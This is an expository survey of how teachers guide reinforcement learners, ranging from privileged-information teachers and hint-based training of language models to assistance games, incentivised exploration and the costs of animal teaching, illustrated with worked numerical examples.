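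A likely reason is that the trainer has to reverse earlier lessons in this task. Suppose the trainer has punished the dog three times with −1 for going right and now rewards it with 1 for the same move. The Q-learners in this experiment had a large step size of 0.9, so with γ at 0 the value of going right jumps from almost −1 to 0.8. If the dog instead adds up its feedback, the total rises only from −3 to −2, and if it averages the feedback, the average rises only from −1 to −0.5. Chuang and colleagues concluded that people teach as if the learner responds mainly to the latest reward and doesn't look ahead.

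A learner like that is easy to steer but poor at learning on its own. With γ at 0, value never spreads back from the goal, so the learner could learn to step into G from neighboring squares, but it would have no reason to prefer any direction elsewhere in the room.

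## Hints from a teacher who knows more than the learner

The people who trained Chuang and colleagues' virtual dog could see its Q-values, but both they and the dog knew where the door was. A teacher often also has privileged information, such as what lies behind a wall or the answer to a maths problem. This information helps the teacher perform the task, but it can make the teacher a bad example for the learner.

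Suppose a corridor ends at a wall and forks left and right. One branch leads to a prize worth 1 and the other to a pit worth −1, and the prize and pit swap places at random between trips. The learner can't see either, but a side passage leads to a peephole that shows which branch holds the prize. The teacher can see through the wall, so it walks past the side passage and takes the branch with the prize.

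A learner that copies the teacher does well until it reaches the fork. The teacher goes left on half its trips and right on the other half, but these situations look identical to the learner, so it also goes each way half the time. If the prize is six steps away and γ is 0.9, the teacher's trips are worth 0.59 each, while the learner's average 0. Visiting the peephole would add four steps and make each of the learner's trips worth 0.39. The teacher never needs to look through the peephole, so the learner never discovers this, however many trips it copies.

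Asking the teacher for advice wouldn't help either, because it would tell a learner standing at the peephole to go back to the fork. Even a flawless teacher with the same body as the learner gives the wrong example here, so the problem goes beyond Lin's remark that people and robots sense different things.

### Following the teacher only while it helps

Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, used a maze of this kind called Tiger Door, with a button in place of the peephole. A pure imitator reached the goal in only half of its trips. Their remedy was to let the learner use its own rewards as well, and to adjust how much it imitated the teacher as it went along. The learner tries to maximise

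Σ γᵗ · (rₜ − w · Hₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and Hₜ is a penalty that grows when the learner favours actions the teacher would be unlikely to take. If the weight w is too small, the learner gets little help. If it is too large, the learner never leaves the teacher's route to press the button.

To set the weight, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a second learner on reward alone and kept comparing the two. They write w as α/(1 + λ), where α is the largest weight allowed, and update λ by the rule

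λ ← λ − μ · (J_guided − J_alone)

where each J is a learner's estimated total reward, μ is a step size, and λ can't fall below zero. Suppose α is 2, λ is 1 and μ is 1, so that w is 1. If the guided learner is ahead by 0.3, λ falls to 0.7 and w rises to 1.18. If it is behind by 0.3, w falls to 0.87. The two learners also share their records, so the one without a teacher can learn from trips that the teacher made possible.

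In the hardest test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a given position by touch alone. The teacher could see the pen and succeeded 78% of the time. The learner had to run its fingers along the pen to find out how it was lying, which the teacher never did. Learners trained on reward alone succeeded 47% of the time, those trained by imitation 54%, and those trained with TGRL 73%.

TGRL also worked with a poor teacher. In Tiger Door, the learner eventually reached the goal every time, even when its teacher succeeded only 40% of the time. In a harder maze with lava, where learning from reward alone failed, a learner whose teacher succeeded 40% of the time reached a 65% success rate.

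An earlier method, ADVISOR, gives the teacher's actions less weight in places where an imitator can't match them. In Tiger Door the first such place is the fork, and by then the learner has already passed the button. TGRL avoids this problem by comparing whole trips by guided and unguided learners. But a learner that must depart far from the teacher's behaviour may get worse before it gets better, and meanwhile the comparison favours staying close to the teacher. The comparison also means little if the unguided learner learns nothing, because then even a badly guided learner looks good.

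### A teacher that has to search too

Another solution is to hide from the teacher whatever is hidden from the learner. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that must adapt to new tasks after training. Its parameters are fixed by then, so it can improve only by using the record of its earlier attempts, which it receives as input. It learns to do this by training on records of a teacher that starts out ignorant and improves.

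One of their tasks is a dark grid of 13 by 13 squares with a hidden goal and 50 hidden obstacles. Hitting an obstacle uses up part of a safety budget, B, of at most 15. The teacher doesn't know where anything is. On each square it tries a new move with probability

0.1 + 0.9 · min(B/15, 1)

and otherwise waits, though never more than twice in a row. With the full budget it always tries something new, with 5 left it does so 40% of the time, and with nothing left 10% of the time. It never repeats a move that has hit an obstacle. When it has tried everything on its square, it walks to the nearest square with an untried move. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest safe path it knows. To check that the teacher wasn't using hidden facts, the researchers ran it again on the recorded observations alone, and it reproduced every record from the grid.

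In the corridor with the peephole, a teacher restricted like this would have to go and look, so its demonstrations would include the looking. They would also show what to do after finding the goal, which records of aimless exploration would not.

Networks trained on records from an ordinary safe learning algorithm did badly on some of the same tasks. In two running tasks with a hidden speed limit, their scores stayed below zero, while the same kind of network trained on the new teacher's records averaged 207 and 351 on its last three trips. In a navigation task where the earlier networks rarely reached the goal, those trained on the new teacher's records reached it 49% of the time, but only 17% of the time in a similar task. In both navigation tasks, the test goals were mostly near the edges, while the training goals had been near the centre.

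Kwon and colleagues didn't compare their teacher with one that could see the goal, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from hiding the goal from it. They also had to write a separate search procedure for each type of task. That is feasible for a grid, but nobody has a reliable procedure for finding the proof of a hard theorem, and for that task it is much easier to get a teacher that already knows the answer.

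### Eight failures and nothing to learn

Developers train language models to reason by giving them problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others in its group. In its simplest form, the advantage of attempt i is

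Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 7/8 and each failure's advantage is −1/8. The update makes the words of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1/1,000 and K = 8, this is 0.8%, so fewer than one problem in 100 gives any signal. Raising the chance to 50% would take 693 attempts per problem. A group in which every attempt succeeds also gives no signal, because all the advantages are again zero. The table shows the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure.

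| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that the group gives a signal |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A hint can move a problem from the top of this table to the middle, but one that gives too much away moves it to the bottom.

Hard problems are common in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a model with four billion parameters failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a standard training set. Rewarding the model for less predictable word choices, to get it to explore by itself, made its text increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Adding easier problems, in the hope that skills would carry over, made matters worse. The model kept improving on what it could already do, but its progress on the hard problems stalled.

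### Starting partway through the solution

Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human-written solution and told it to continue from there. For each problem they looked for the shortest opening that led the untrained model to at least one correct answer. If none did, they used a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. Half the practice set consisted of problems with these hints, and the other half was the same problems without them.

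They chose 256 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved without hints after training only on these 256. HMMT is a mathematics competition whose problems were not used in training.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
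| Reward only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Reward, half the problems with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Copying full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Copying hints plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 30.1 |

Hints mainly widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve, and did less to make it reliable. They also protected it from being distracted by easy problems. When the researchers added about 1,000 easy problems, the model scored 2.2% on a single attempt at the hard problems without hints and 14.0% with them. Making the model copy the same human solutions was harmful. Qu and colleagues attribute this to people writing solutions in a style that doesn't match how the model reasons, so that copying them disrupts its own methods.

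The hint works rather like placing a learner beside the lower doorway of the room. From there the learner can find the goal by luck and learn the last few steps, and afterwards it only has to find its way to the doorway. But a language model might never write the opening of the human solution by itself. Qu and colleagues think the model overcomes this problem by going back over earlier steps, as reasoning models often do, so that it also practises from points it could have reached without help.

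To test this, they told the model to use the hint without repeating or rephrasing any of it. The model then solved more of the problems that came with hints and fewer of those that didn't. This fits their explanation, and it also shows that a learner can get better at using hints without getting better at solving problems on its own.

### Taking the hint away

A system that trains on checkable answers can withdraw help problem by problem, whereas an advice budget runs out whether or not the learner is ready. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that begins with no hints. If every attempt at a problem fails, the method shows the model the first 1/N of the solution in the next round of training, and later hints depend on the model's results. The method keeps a hinted attempt only if it scores higher than every unhinted attempt at the same problem.

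The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) continuously adjusts the length of the opening to keep each problem near the middle of the table above. This is possible because success rises almost steadily with length. The model also has less left to write, so it got through the training problems about 2.1 times with the computation that ordinary GRPO used to get through them once.

A fixed solution is not adapted to the learner's mistakes, so *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints after reading one of the learner's failed attempts. It also warns that a hint can produce a mixture of successes and failures without improving the learner's performance once the hint is removed.

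Hints also create a technical problem. If the update treated a human-written opening as the model's own work, it would push the model towards words it would hardly ever choose, which can make training unstable. Qu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the opening in the input and updating only on the words the model wrote after it. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the same idea to openings from successful attempts saved in earlier runs. This method reached the same training reward as copying those attempts and then practising, but with half the computation, and its final reward was three times as high.

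But the model's own words also depended on the hint. The method in *Beacon* (2026) removes the hint from the input before the update, so that the model learns to produce the successful attempt in response to the bare problem. The attempt then comes from a different distribution than the one being updated. The standard correction multiplies the update for each word by

(probability of the word without the hint) / (probability with the hint when the model wrote it)

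Suppose the hint raised the probability of the decisive word from 0.01 to 0.5. The correction shrinks the update for that word to a fiftieth, so the model learns little of what the hint was meant to teach. Without the correction, the model may learn to write a step it has no reason to take without the hint. If the hint stays in the input, the ratio starts at 1 and the problem disappears, but the model is then practising an easier task, and the skill has to carry over to problems without hints.

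### A teacher rewarded for being understood

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher rather than the learner. The teacher receives a problem and its correct solution, and writes an explanation that connects them. The learner, a separate model, later trains by copying these explanations.

The teacher doesn't have to find the answer, so it can't get stuck on problems that are too hard for it. Its reward is

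U − λ · L

where U measures how likely the learner finds the correct solution after reading the explanation. It is the average logarithm of the probability the learner gives to each word of the solution. L measures leaps. At each word of the explanation, it compares what the teacher expects to come next, having seen the solution, with what the learner expects without it. Both terms give extra weight to the single worst word, so that the teacher can't hide one huge leap in a long explanation.

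Without L, the teacher could simply state the answer. Suppose an explanation that does this has a U of −0.1 and an L of 2, while a step-by-step explanation has a U of −0.4 and an L of 0.3. With λ at 0.5, the first gets a reward of −1.1 and the second −0.55. A teacher that turned left at the corridor's fork without a reason would be penalised in the same way, because the learner has no grounds for expecting left over right.

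Cetin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter teacher on about 17,000 problems. They compared its explanations with reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and edited by another model. The table gives the learners' average scores on three sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Learner | Before | R1, 1,000 problems | New teacher, 1,000 problems | R1, 17,000 problems | New teacher, 17,000 problems |
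| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher could help a learner more than four times its size. Its advantage was larger with 1,000 problems than with 17,000, where some of the differences were slight. One of the three tests has only 30 questions, and the small learner beat its counterpart on that test by one question.

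The teacher's reward measures whether the learner can follow an explanation, which isn't the same as learning from it. To test whether the two are related, Cetin and colleagues had an early version of the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate learner on the explanations at each rank. The correlation between rank and the learner's performance was over 0.89. Even before the teacher had any reinforcement learning, its top-ranked explanations gave 90% of the improvement that R1's reasoning had given, so much of the benefit may come from choosing good explanations.

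### Rewarding what the teacher wouldn't have said

A model can also be its own teacher. In self-distillation, the model predicts each next word of an attempt twice, once after reading a correct solution and once without it. The predictions made with the solution serve as the teacher's, and those made without it as the learner's. Training usually moves the learner's predictions towards the teacher's, so the model gets feedback on every word instead of a single reward at the end.

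Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, argue that this makes sense when an attempt has failed but can do harm when it has succeeded, because the learner then has to give up its own way of solving the problem. Their method, RLRT, does the reverse. In correct attempts it strengthens the words that the learner favoured more than the teacher did. It multiplies the usual update for each word by

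1 − λ + λ · (P_learner / P_teacher)

after limiting the ratio to a fixed range around 1. Suppose λ is 0.5, and at some point the learner writes "wait", which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher 0.2. The ratio is 1.5, so the update becomes 1.25 times as strong. For "conclude", with 0.2 from the learner and 0.4 from the teacher, it becomes 0.75 times as strong. Failed attempts get the ordinary update.

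The learner favoured words such as "wait", "another" and "consider", while the teacher favoured words such as "conclude", "correct" and "final". A teacher that has read the solution has no reason to hesitate, so a learner that imitates it may stop checking its own work.

The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, calculated from Kim and colleagues' results. Two of the three models had no earlier training in following instructions.

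| Training | 4B base model | 8B base model | 8B model with earlier training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.8 | 27.7 | 38.6 |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 31.7 | 35.2 | 70.4 |
| Reward, favouring the teacher's words | 28.8 | 33.2 | 67.8 |
| Imitating the teacher | collapsed | not compared | 39.5 |
| Reward, favouring the learner's words (RLRT) | 37.4 | 39.4 | 72.0 |

Even a mild pull towards the teacher did worse than no teacher at all. But Kim and colleagues' own mathematics gives a reason to be cautious about pushing the other way. They model the ideal teacher as the learner itself, given that it is going to succeed. By Bayes' rule, its probability for a word is then

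P_teacher = P_learner × (chance of success after this word) / (average chance of success)

so a word with a ratio above 1 is one that makes success less likely than average. If the ratio for "wait" is 1.5, the chance of success after it is only two-thirds of the average. RLRT would then be strengthening risky choices that happened to work.

The defence of this method is that a real teacher has read one particular solution and underrates other good ones. The results support this, at least for mathematics, but the method depends on checking the answer. Applying the weighting to failed attempts as well made the text longer and more random, and training collapsed after about 40 steps.

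Cetin and colleagues penalise a teacher for steps the learner wouldn't expect, an approach suited to learners that can't yet find an answer. Kim and colleagues reward a learner for successful steps the teacher wouldn't expect, so their approach needs answers the learner has already found. Combining the two may not be simple. A method that used the teacher only for failed attempts and ordinary rewards for successful ones scored 27.9 on the 8B model with earlier training, well below the model's score before this training began.

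### Whether guidance narrows what the learner finds

One way to measure how broadly a learner searches is to give it many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With 16 attempts, Kim and colleagues' 8B base model averaged 55.4% after ordinary training, 52.9% when the update favoured the teacher's words and 65.5% when it favoured the learner's. Following a teacher that has seen the answer can therefore narrow the learner's search, and reversing the teacher's signal can broaden it.

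Hints can also narrow learning by tying it to the practice problems. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained a small model on 64 programming problems and tested it on problems increasingly different from those. Some learners received pseudocode, an outline of the program in plain steps, and others received only the key idea. The researchers compared the learners at the point where each solved about 60% of its practice problems.

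| Training | Steps | Practice problems | Same problems in another programming language | Same problems, new story | Same type of problem | Unrelated problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| Reward only | 170 | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| Reward and pseudocode | 70 | 60% | 57% | 38% | 23% | 27% |
| Reward and key idea | 60 | 60% | 56% | 35% | 22% | 29% |
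| Self-distillation | 60 | 61% | 51% | 40% | 13% | 16% |

The learners given hints reached the same level in less than half the time as those without hints. They did just as well on other versions of the same problems, but worse on new ones. Self-distillation left the model worse at new problems than it had been before training.

Part of the hinted learners' shortfall may come from having practised less. After 60 steps, the learner without hints solved 24% of the problems of the same type and 29% of the unrelated ones, and the learner given the key idea as a hint did almost the same. By then, hints had sped up learning of the practice problems without slowing progress on either test. Later, the learner without hints did better on problems of the same type, solving 33% after 120 steps, compared with 21% for the hinted learner after 110. Both solved 30% of the unrelated problems. With only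 64 problems in each test, differences of a few points mean little, but a 12-point gap is harder to dismiss.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Qu and colleagues' hints raised scores on a competition that was not part of the training. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) reports that, when rewards were rare, three kinds of hint-based training beat ordinary GRPO by 10.4 to 11.4 percentage points on mathematics problems with pictures. After training on an easier set of problems, the models trained with hints also improved significantly in a different domain, by 6.2 to 7.8 points, while GRPO alone made no significant difference.

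How the help ends may explain some of the disagreement. Qu and colleagues' learner practiced without hints half the time, so throughout training it was also learning the task it would face in the test. In the experiments with pictures, general guidance worked if it faded as the learner began to succeed on its own, but guidance that targeted particular weaknesses and never faded did not.

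## What the teacher is assumed to want

Most research on teaching assumes that the teacher wants the learner to succeed, as developers do when they give a language model hints and fade them out as it improves. Whitehead argued that intelligent agents in nature live in a "benevolent society" that guides their learning. The critic that guides the learner in his work has no reason of its own to help and loses nothing by helping. Price and Boutilier doubted that learners could count on such a willing teacher, so they argued for learning by watching.

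Some later models give the teacher an explicit motive. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a person and a robot the same reward, so the person gains from whatever the robot learns. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) describes a planner that wants people to try things for one another's benefit. Other models focus on what the teacher knows. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a teacher whose picture of the learner can go out of date, for instance if someone else has since taught the learner.

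| Teacher or mentor | What it wants | What teaching costs it | What it knows of the learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitehead's critic | The learner to act optimally | Nothing stated | Its state and latest action |
| Price and Boutilier's mentor | Its own reward | Nothing, as it doesn't teach | Nothing |
| Walsh and Goschin's demonstrator | The learner to know how its environment works | Steps of demonstration | What it could still believe |
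| Torrey and Taylor's adviser | The learner to score well | Part of a fixed budget | Its state, sometimes its next action |
| Zhang and colleagues' trainer | Any target policy | Steps of training, but not the size of the rewards | Its Q-values and learning rule |
| The teacher in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements* | The learner to know the true reward | Part of a fixed budget | An estimate of its beliefs |
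| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' person | The most reward for both | Reward lost while demonstrating | How it interprets behaviour |
| Mansour and colleagues' planner | The most reward for all learners together | No payments, but it must keep every learner willing | Its initial beliefs |

How well a teacher knows its learner and whether it wants to help are separate assumptions. Zhang and colleagues' trainer knows more about its learner than any other teacher in the table, but its target policy may be bad for the learner. The teacher with an outdated picture of the learner wants to help but wastes lessons on things the learner already knows. In that model, the learner can help by stating what it has understood. The learner also keeps track of what each teacher probably thinks the learner knows.

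### When teaching is worth the trouble

Suppose teaching costs the teacher c and raises the learner's total return by G, and the teacher receives a share b of that gain. A teacher that looks after its own interests teaches only if

bG > c

In the room with two doorways, the expert gave up 0.09 on one trip to show the learner the lower doorway, and the learner gained 0.16 on every trip afterwards. If the learner will make only one more trip, the expert needs a share of more than 55% to justify the detour. If it will make ten, a share of 6% is enough. G includes only what the learner wouldn't have gained without the lesson. If the learner would have found the doorway by itself after three trips, it gains from the lesson only on those three, and the expert needs a share of at least 18%.

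Price and Boutilier give three reasons why a mentor might not teach, and all three fit this condition. The lack of a common language makes c very large, a mentor with nothing to gain has a b of zero, and a competitor has a negative b.

Torrey and Taylor's adviser acts as if the learner's score were its own, so its b is 1. Giving advice doesn't reduce its reward, but it leaves one fewer piece of advice for later. Suppose the adviser has one piece left, which would gain the learner 40 points now. If there is a one-in-five chance that the learner will later make a mistake that would lose it 450 points, saving the advice is worth 90 points on average. So c is 90, which is more than 40, and the adviser should save its advice. The threshold in importance advising is a crude, fixed estimate of c.

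A teammate that receives the team's whole reward also has a b of 1, and should teach whenever the team gains more than it loses. If four teammates divide the reward equally, b falls to a quarter. This doesn't change the decision when teaching only takes time in which the teacher could have earned something for the team, because the teacher bears only a quarter of that loss as well. The division matters when the loss is the teacher's alone, such as effort or battery charge. The team's gain from the lesson then has to be more than four times the teacher's loss.

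A rival in a zero-sum game has a b of −1, so it won't teach anything useful even if teaching has no cost. It may teach something false instead of staying silent. A false lesson that lowers the learner's return by 0.3 is worth 0.3 to the rival, which will give the lesson if the cost of teaching it is below 0.3.

The condition treats each lesson as a single decision, so it leaves out reputation and the hope of a favour in return. It also requires the teacher to estimate G, which is hard when the teacher knows little about the learner.

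### What teaching costs an animal

Biologists who follow Caro and Hauser judge whether an animal is teaching partly by what it gives up. Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Lessons from animal teaching*, quote the full definition, which also requires the teacher to encourage or punish the observer's behaviour, give the observer experience or set it an example.

Some ants meet this standard. An ant that has found food can lead a nest-mate to it, running on quickly only after the follower taps it with its antennae. The leader takes about four times as long to reach the food as it would alone. Ants sometimes carry a nest-mate instead, which is faster than leading, but the passenger travels upside down and facing backwards and almost certainly learns nothing about the route. The leader gains a helper at the food either way, so the slower method makes sense if its function is to teach the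 route.

Animal teachers may know very little about their pupils. Meerkats give older pups livelier prey, but they judge age mainly by the pups' begging calls. When researchers played the calls of older pups to groups with young pups, the adults brought live prey that the pups couldn't handle.

Whether the teacher makes a sacrifice is an imperfect test of teaching. Parents make a sacrifice to feed their young and pass on food preferences by doing so, but feeding may have evolved only because it keeps the young alive. The test also misses teaching that benefits the teacher immediately. For example, it would exclude a teammate that is rewarded as soon as its advice works, even though the teammate's choices depend entirely on their effect on the learner. Hoppitt and colleagues use the test to detect teaching, but in their view a behaviour is teaching because it evolved to pass on knowledge or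 skills.

Evolution has its own version of the cost-and-share condition, known as Hamilton's rule, in which b is the relatedness of the two animals. Fogarty, Strimling and Laland (2011), in *The Evolution of Teaching*, applied the idea to a population in which individuals can learn a useful skill by themselves, by copying or from a teacher. After some rearranging, their condition for teaching to spread is

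r · i · (T − S) · (fw − 1) > w · (1 − f) · (A + iS) + e

Here r is relatedness and i is the proportion of the population that has the skill. T, S and A are the chances of learning it from a teacher, by copying, and alone. The skill multiplies an animal's fitness by w, but time spent teaching reduces that fitness to a fraction f. Every animal capable of teaching also has a fixed fitness penalty, e. The left side is what teaching adds to copying, weighted by relatedness, and the right side is the loss of fitness from teaching.

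Suppose the skill doubles fitness, T is 0.9, S is 0.5, A is 0.1 and e is 0.001. Then 54% of the population has the skill before teaching appears. If teaching lowers the teacher's fitness by 5%, it spreads when relatedness exceeds about 0.2, so it would spread among full siblings (0.5) but not first cousins (0.125). If copying works 80% of the time instead of 50%, relatedness would have to exceed 1, so teaching couldn't spread even among identical twins.

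Fogarty and colleagues suggest this is why chimpanzees, which are good at learning from each other, seem to teach little or not at all, while ants do teach. Very difficult skills don't favour teaching either, because few potential teachers have them. The researchers argue that humans became an exception because knowledge accumulates over generations, which leaves people with valuable things to teach that hardly anyone could discover alone.

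The same reasoning applies to artificial learners. As a learner gets better at learning by observation, it gains less from being taught, so its mentor has less reason to teach it.

### Teaching for a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed a game, now often called an *assistance game*, in which a person knows what is valuable and a robot doesn't. Both receive the person's reward. The person may teach and the robot may learn without being told to, because doing so raises the reward they share.

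In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person first makes two of one kind or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person just makes whatever she values most. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 0.5, and since the average of those values is 0.25, it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that she values both equally, so it makes 50 of each. Now let θ be 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

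| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Making the slightly worse pair loses her 0.02 but gains her 4.1 from the robot's work. This is the cost-and-share condition with b = 1.

Making one of each leads to a total value of 51, while making two of her favourite leads to 92 times the value of that item. So she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. These strategies are stable because a robot that expects her to behave this way still does best by responding to one of each with 50 of each.

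The average benefit is small, however, because this robot can already learn most of what it needs from her ordinary behaviour. Her choice changes for only 11% of the possible values of θ, and the expected total across all values rises from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested demonstrations on a grid with rewards in several places. A simulated person steered a robot for the first half of the time, then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. An expert demonstration went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrations maximised

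reward collected − η · (mismatch)²

where the mismatch is the difference between the features of the squares on this one path and the average features the robot would expect from someone with the person's true preferences. The weight η determines how much reward the person gives up to communicate. In the example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate, the instructive path visited both areas of high reward.

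Across 500 random sets of preferences, the instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including how much reward the robot later lost through its mistakes. They worked best when the robot expected a moderately skilled person. If it expected perfection, many different preferences could explain the same path, and if it expected random movement, it learned nothing.

The best pair of policies requires the person and robot to coordinate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program people to follow their half. The grid experiment requires less coordination because only the person adapts, while the robot keeps assuming that it is watching an expert. Their theory predicts that experienced users will adapt this way on their own. Designers should therefore expect that some demonstrations won't show the person's best performance.

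### Persuading learners to explore for each other

A teacher may want the learner to explore when the learner would rather not. Exploring means giving up some reward now to gain more later, so a learner that acts only once prefers to leave it to others. *Incentivised exploration* studies a principal, such as a review website, that advises a long series of such learners. The principal knows only what earlier learners have found out about the task, but that is still more than each new learner knows.

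Suppose a town has an old restaurant and a new one. The old one has a quality of 0.7 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 otherwise, so its average is 0.6. The new one is equally likely to have a quality of 0 or 1, so its average is 0.5. The first diner goes to the old restaurant and reports its quality. If a website publishes a report of 0.7, nobody will ever try the new restaurant, even though it has a 50% chance of being better.

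The website can do more by publishing only a recommendation. It sends the second diner to the new restaurant whenever the old one is bad, and slightly less than three-eighths of the time when the old one is good. A diner sent there can't tell which case applies. Given the recommendation, the old restaurant's expected quality is just under 0.5, so the diner's best choice is to follow the advice.

Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, gives general formulas for this situation. Let v_H and v_L be the two possible qualities of the first option, and μ₁ and μ₂ the average qualities of the two options. The second learner explores with probability

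(v_H − μ₁) / (v_H − v_L) if the principal reveals everything,

(v_H − μ₁) / (v_H − μ₂) at most if it reveals only what it chooses.

For the restaurants these come to 20% and 50%.

Mansour and colleagues describe this as fair to each learner, since none can expect to do worse than by ignoring the advice. That is true in the example, but secrecy still leaves the second diner worse off than published reviews would. That diner can expect a meal of quality about 0.60, the same as without any website, instead of 0.66. From the third diner onwards, everyone can expect 0.725 instead of 0.68, because the website can more often identify the better restaurant. The gains of two later diners are enough to make up for the second diner's loss, but that loss still falls on a learner, while the principal gives up nothing.

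If the old restaurant could never be worse than 0.5, the website could not make the new one look better by showing an honest history, so it could not persuade anyone to try it. Slivkins also describes a simpler method for noisy results and many rounds, which hides occasional exploration among ordinary recommendations. For these two restaurants, the method is guaranteed to work when it explores in fewer than 2% of rounds. Mansour and colleagues proved that such restrictions need not make the total loss from choosing worse options grow faster in the long run. But they add an initial loss that depends on the learners' beliefs and can be arbitrarily large.

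Exploration is much harder when each learner has to make a series of choices. In *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning*, Simchowitz and Slivkins (2021) studied learners who each make one trip through the same unknown environment. On most trips, a principal shows the learner the true rewards for the places earlier learners explored. On a few, chosen at random, it replaces these rewards with low but plausible ones. The learner knows this can happen but considers it unlikely, so it believes the low numbers and tries something new. Instead of showing false records, the principal could work out which policy they would lead the learner to choose and recommend that policy.

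With S states, A actions and H steps per trip, the method groups the trips into phases, each with

6H / (r · C^(SAH))

learners. Here r is the lowest average reward that learners expect from any action, and C is the probability, in the worst case, that an action's reward is below r/2H. Each phase is certain to try at least one new combination of state, action and step, as long as any reachable one remains. Take two states, two actions and two steps, with every reward equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then r is 0.5 and C is 0.125, and a single phase needs about 400 million learners. This is only an upper limit, and treating every policy as a separate restaurant would be far worse, but it shows how much harder it is to persuade learners than to control them.

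All these results assume that learners understand the principal's method, trust the principal to follow it, and calculate correctly. Slivkins notes that real people may dislike being the one who explores, or refuse advice given without reasons.

### Teachers with aims of their own

The principal in these models wants the best for learners as a group, but Zhang and colleagues allow their trainer any target policy. Suppose the expert in the room wants the lower doorway to itself and uses rewards to teach the learner to go through the upper one. The learner loses 0.16 on every trip, even though the lesson succeeds completely by the trainer's standard. The same mathematics describes teaching and harmful manipulation, so a proof that a method teaches quickly doesn't show that the learner benefits.

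The expert could instead pay the learner to stay away from the lower doorway. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024), a principal offers payments for particular actions. The learner picks the action with the highest total of average reward so far plus payment, and the principal keeps its own reward minus what it paid. A learner that knows both routes would need at least 0.16 per trip to use the upper doorway. The expert would agree to this only if having the lower doorway to itself was worth more than the payment, in which case neither would lose.

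Mansour and colleagues point out that payment has drawbacks when the aim is to gather information. Paying patients to join a medical trial may attract mainly poorer people, whose results may not apply to everyone, and money doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

A teacher whose aims differ somewhat from the learner's can still be useful. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied an adviser that learned by reinforcement what to tell a decision-maker, who responded as well as possible to each message. The adviser could lie, and sending a message didn't itself lower its payoff. When the two wanted the same thing, the adviser learned to send informative messages even if it began with meaningless ones. When their aims differed, the adviser kept cycling through different ways of messaging, yet its messages remained highly informative, and payoffs were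 higher than in any stable arrangement between fully rational players. However, the decision-maker always knew what the adviser's messages currently meant, which a beginner might not.

### Judging a teacher whose motives are unknown

A learner advised by a stranger has to consider both whether the stranger knows the answer and whether it wants the learner to know it. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes research in which people similarly judge a source's competence separately from its motives. To judge motives, they consider the speaker's intentions and whether the situation rewards deception.

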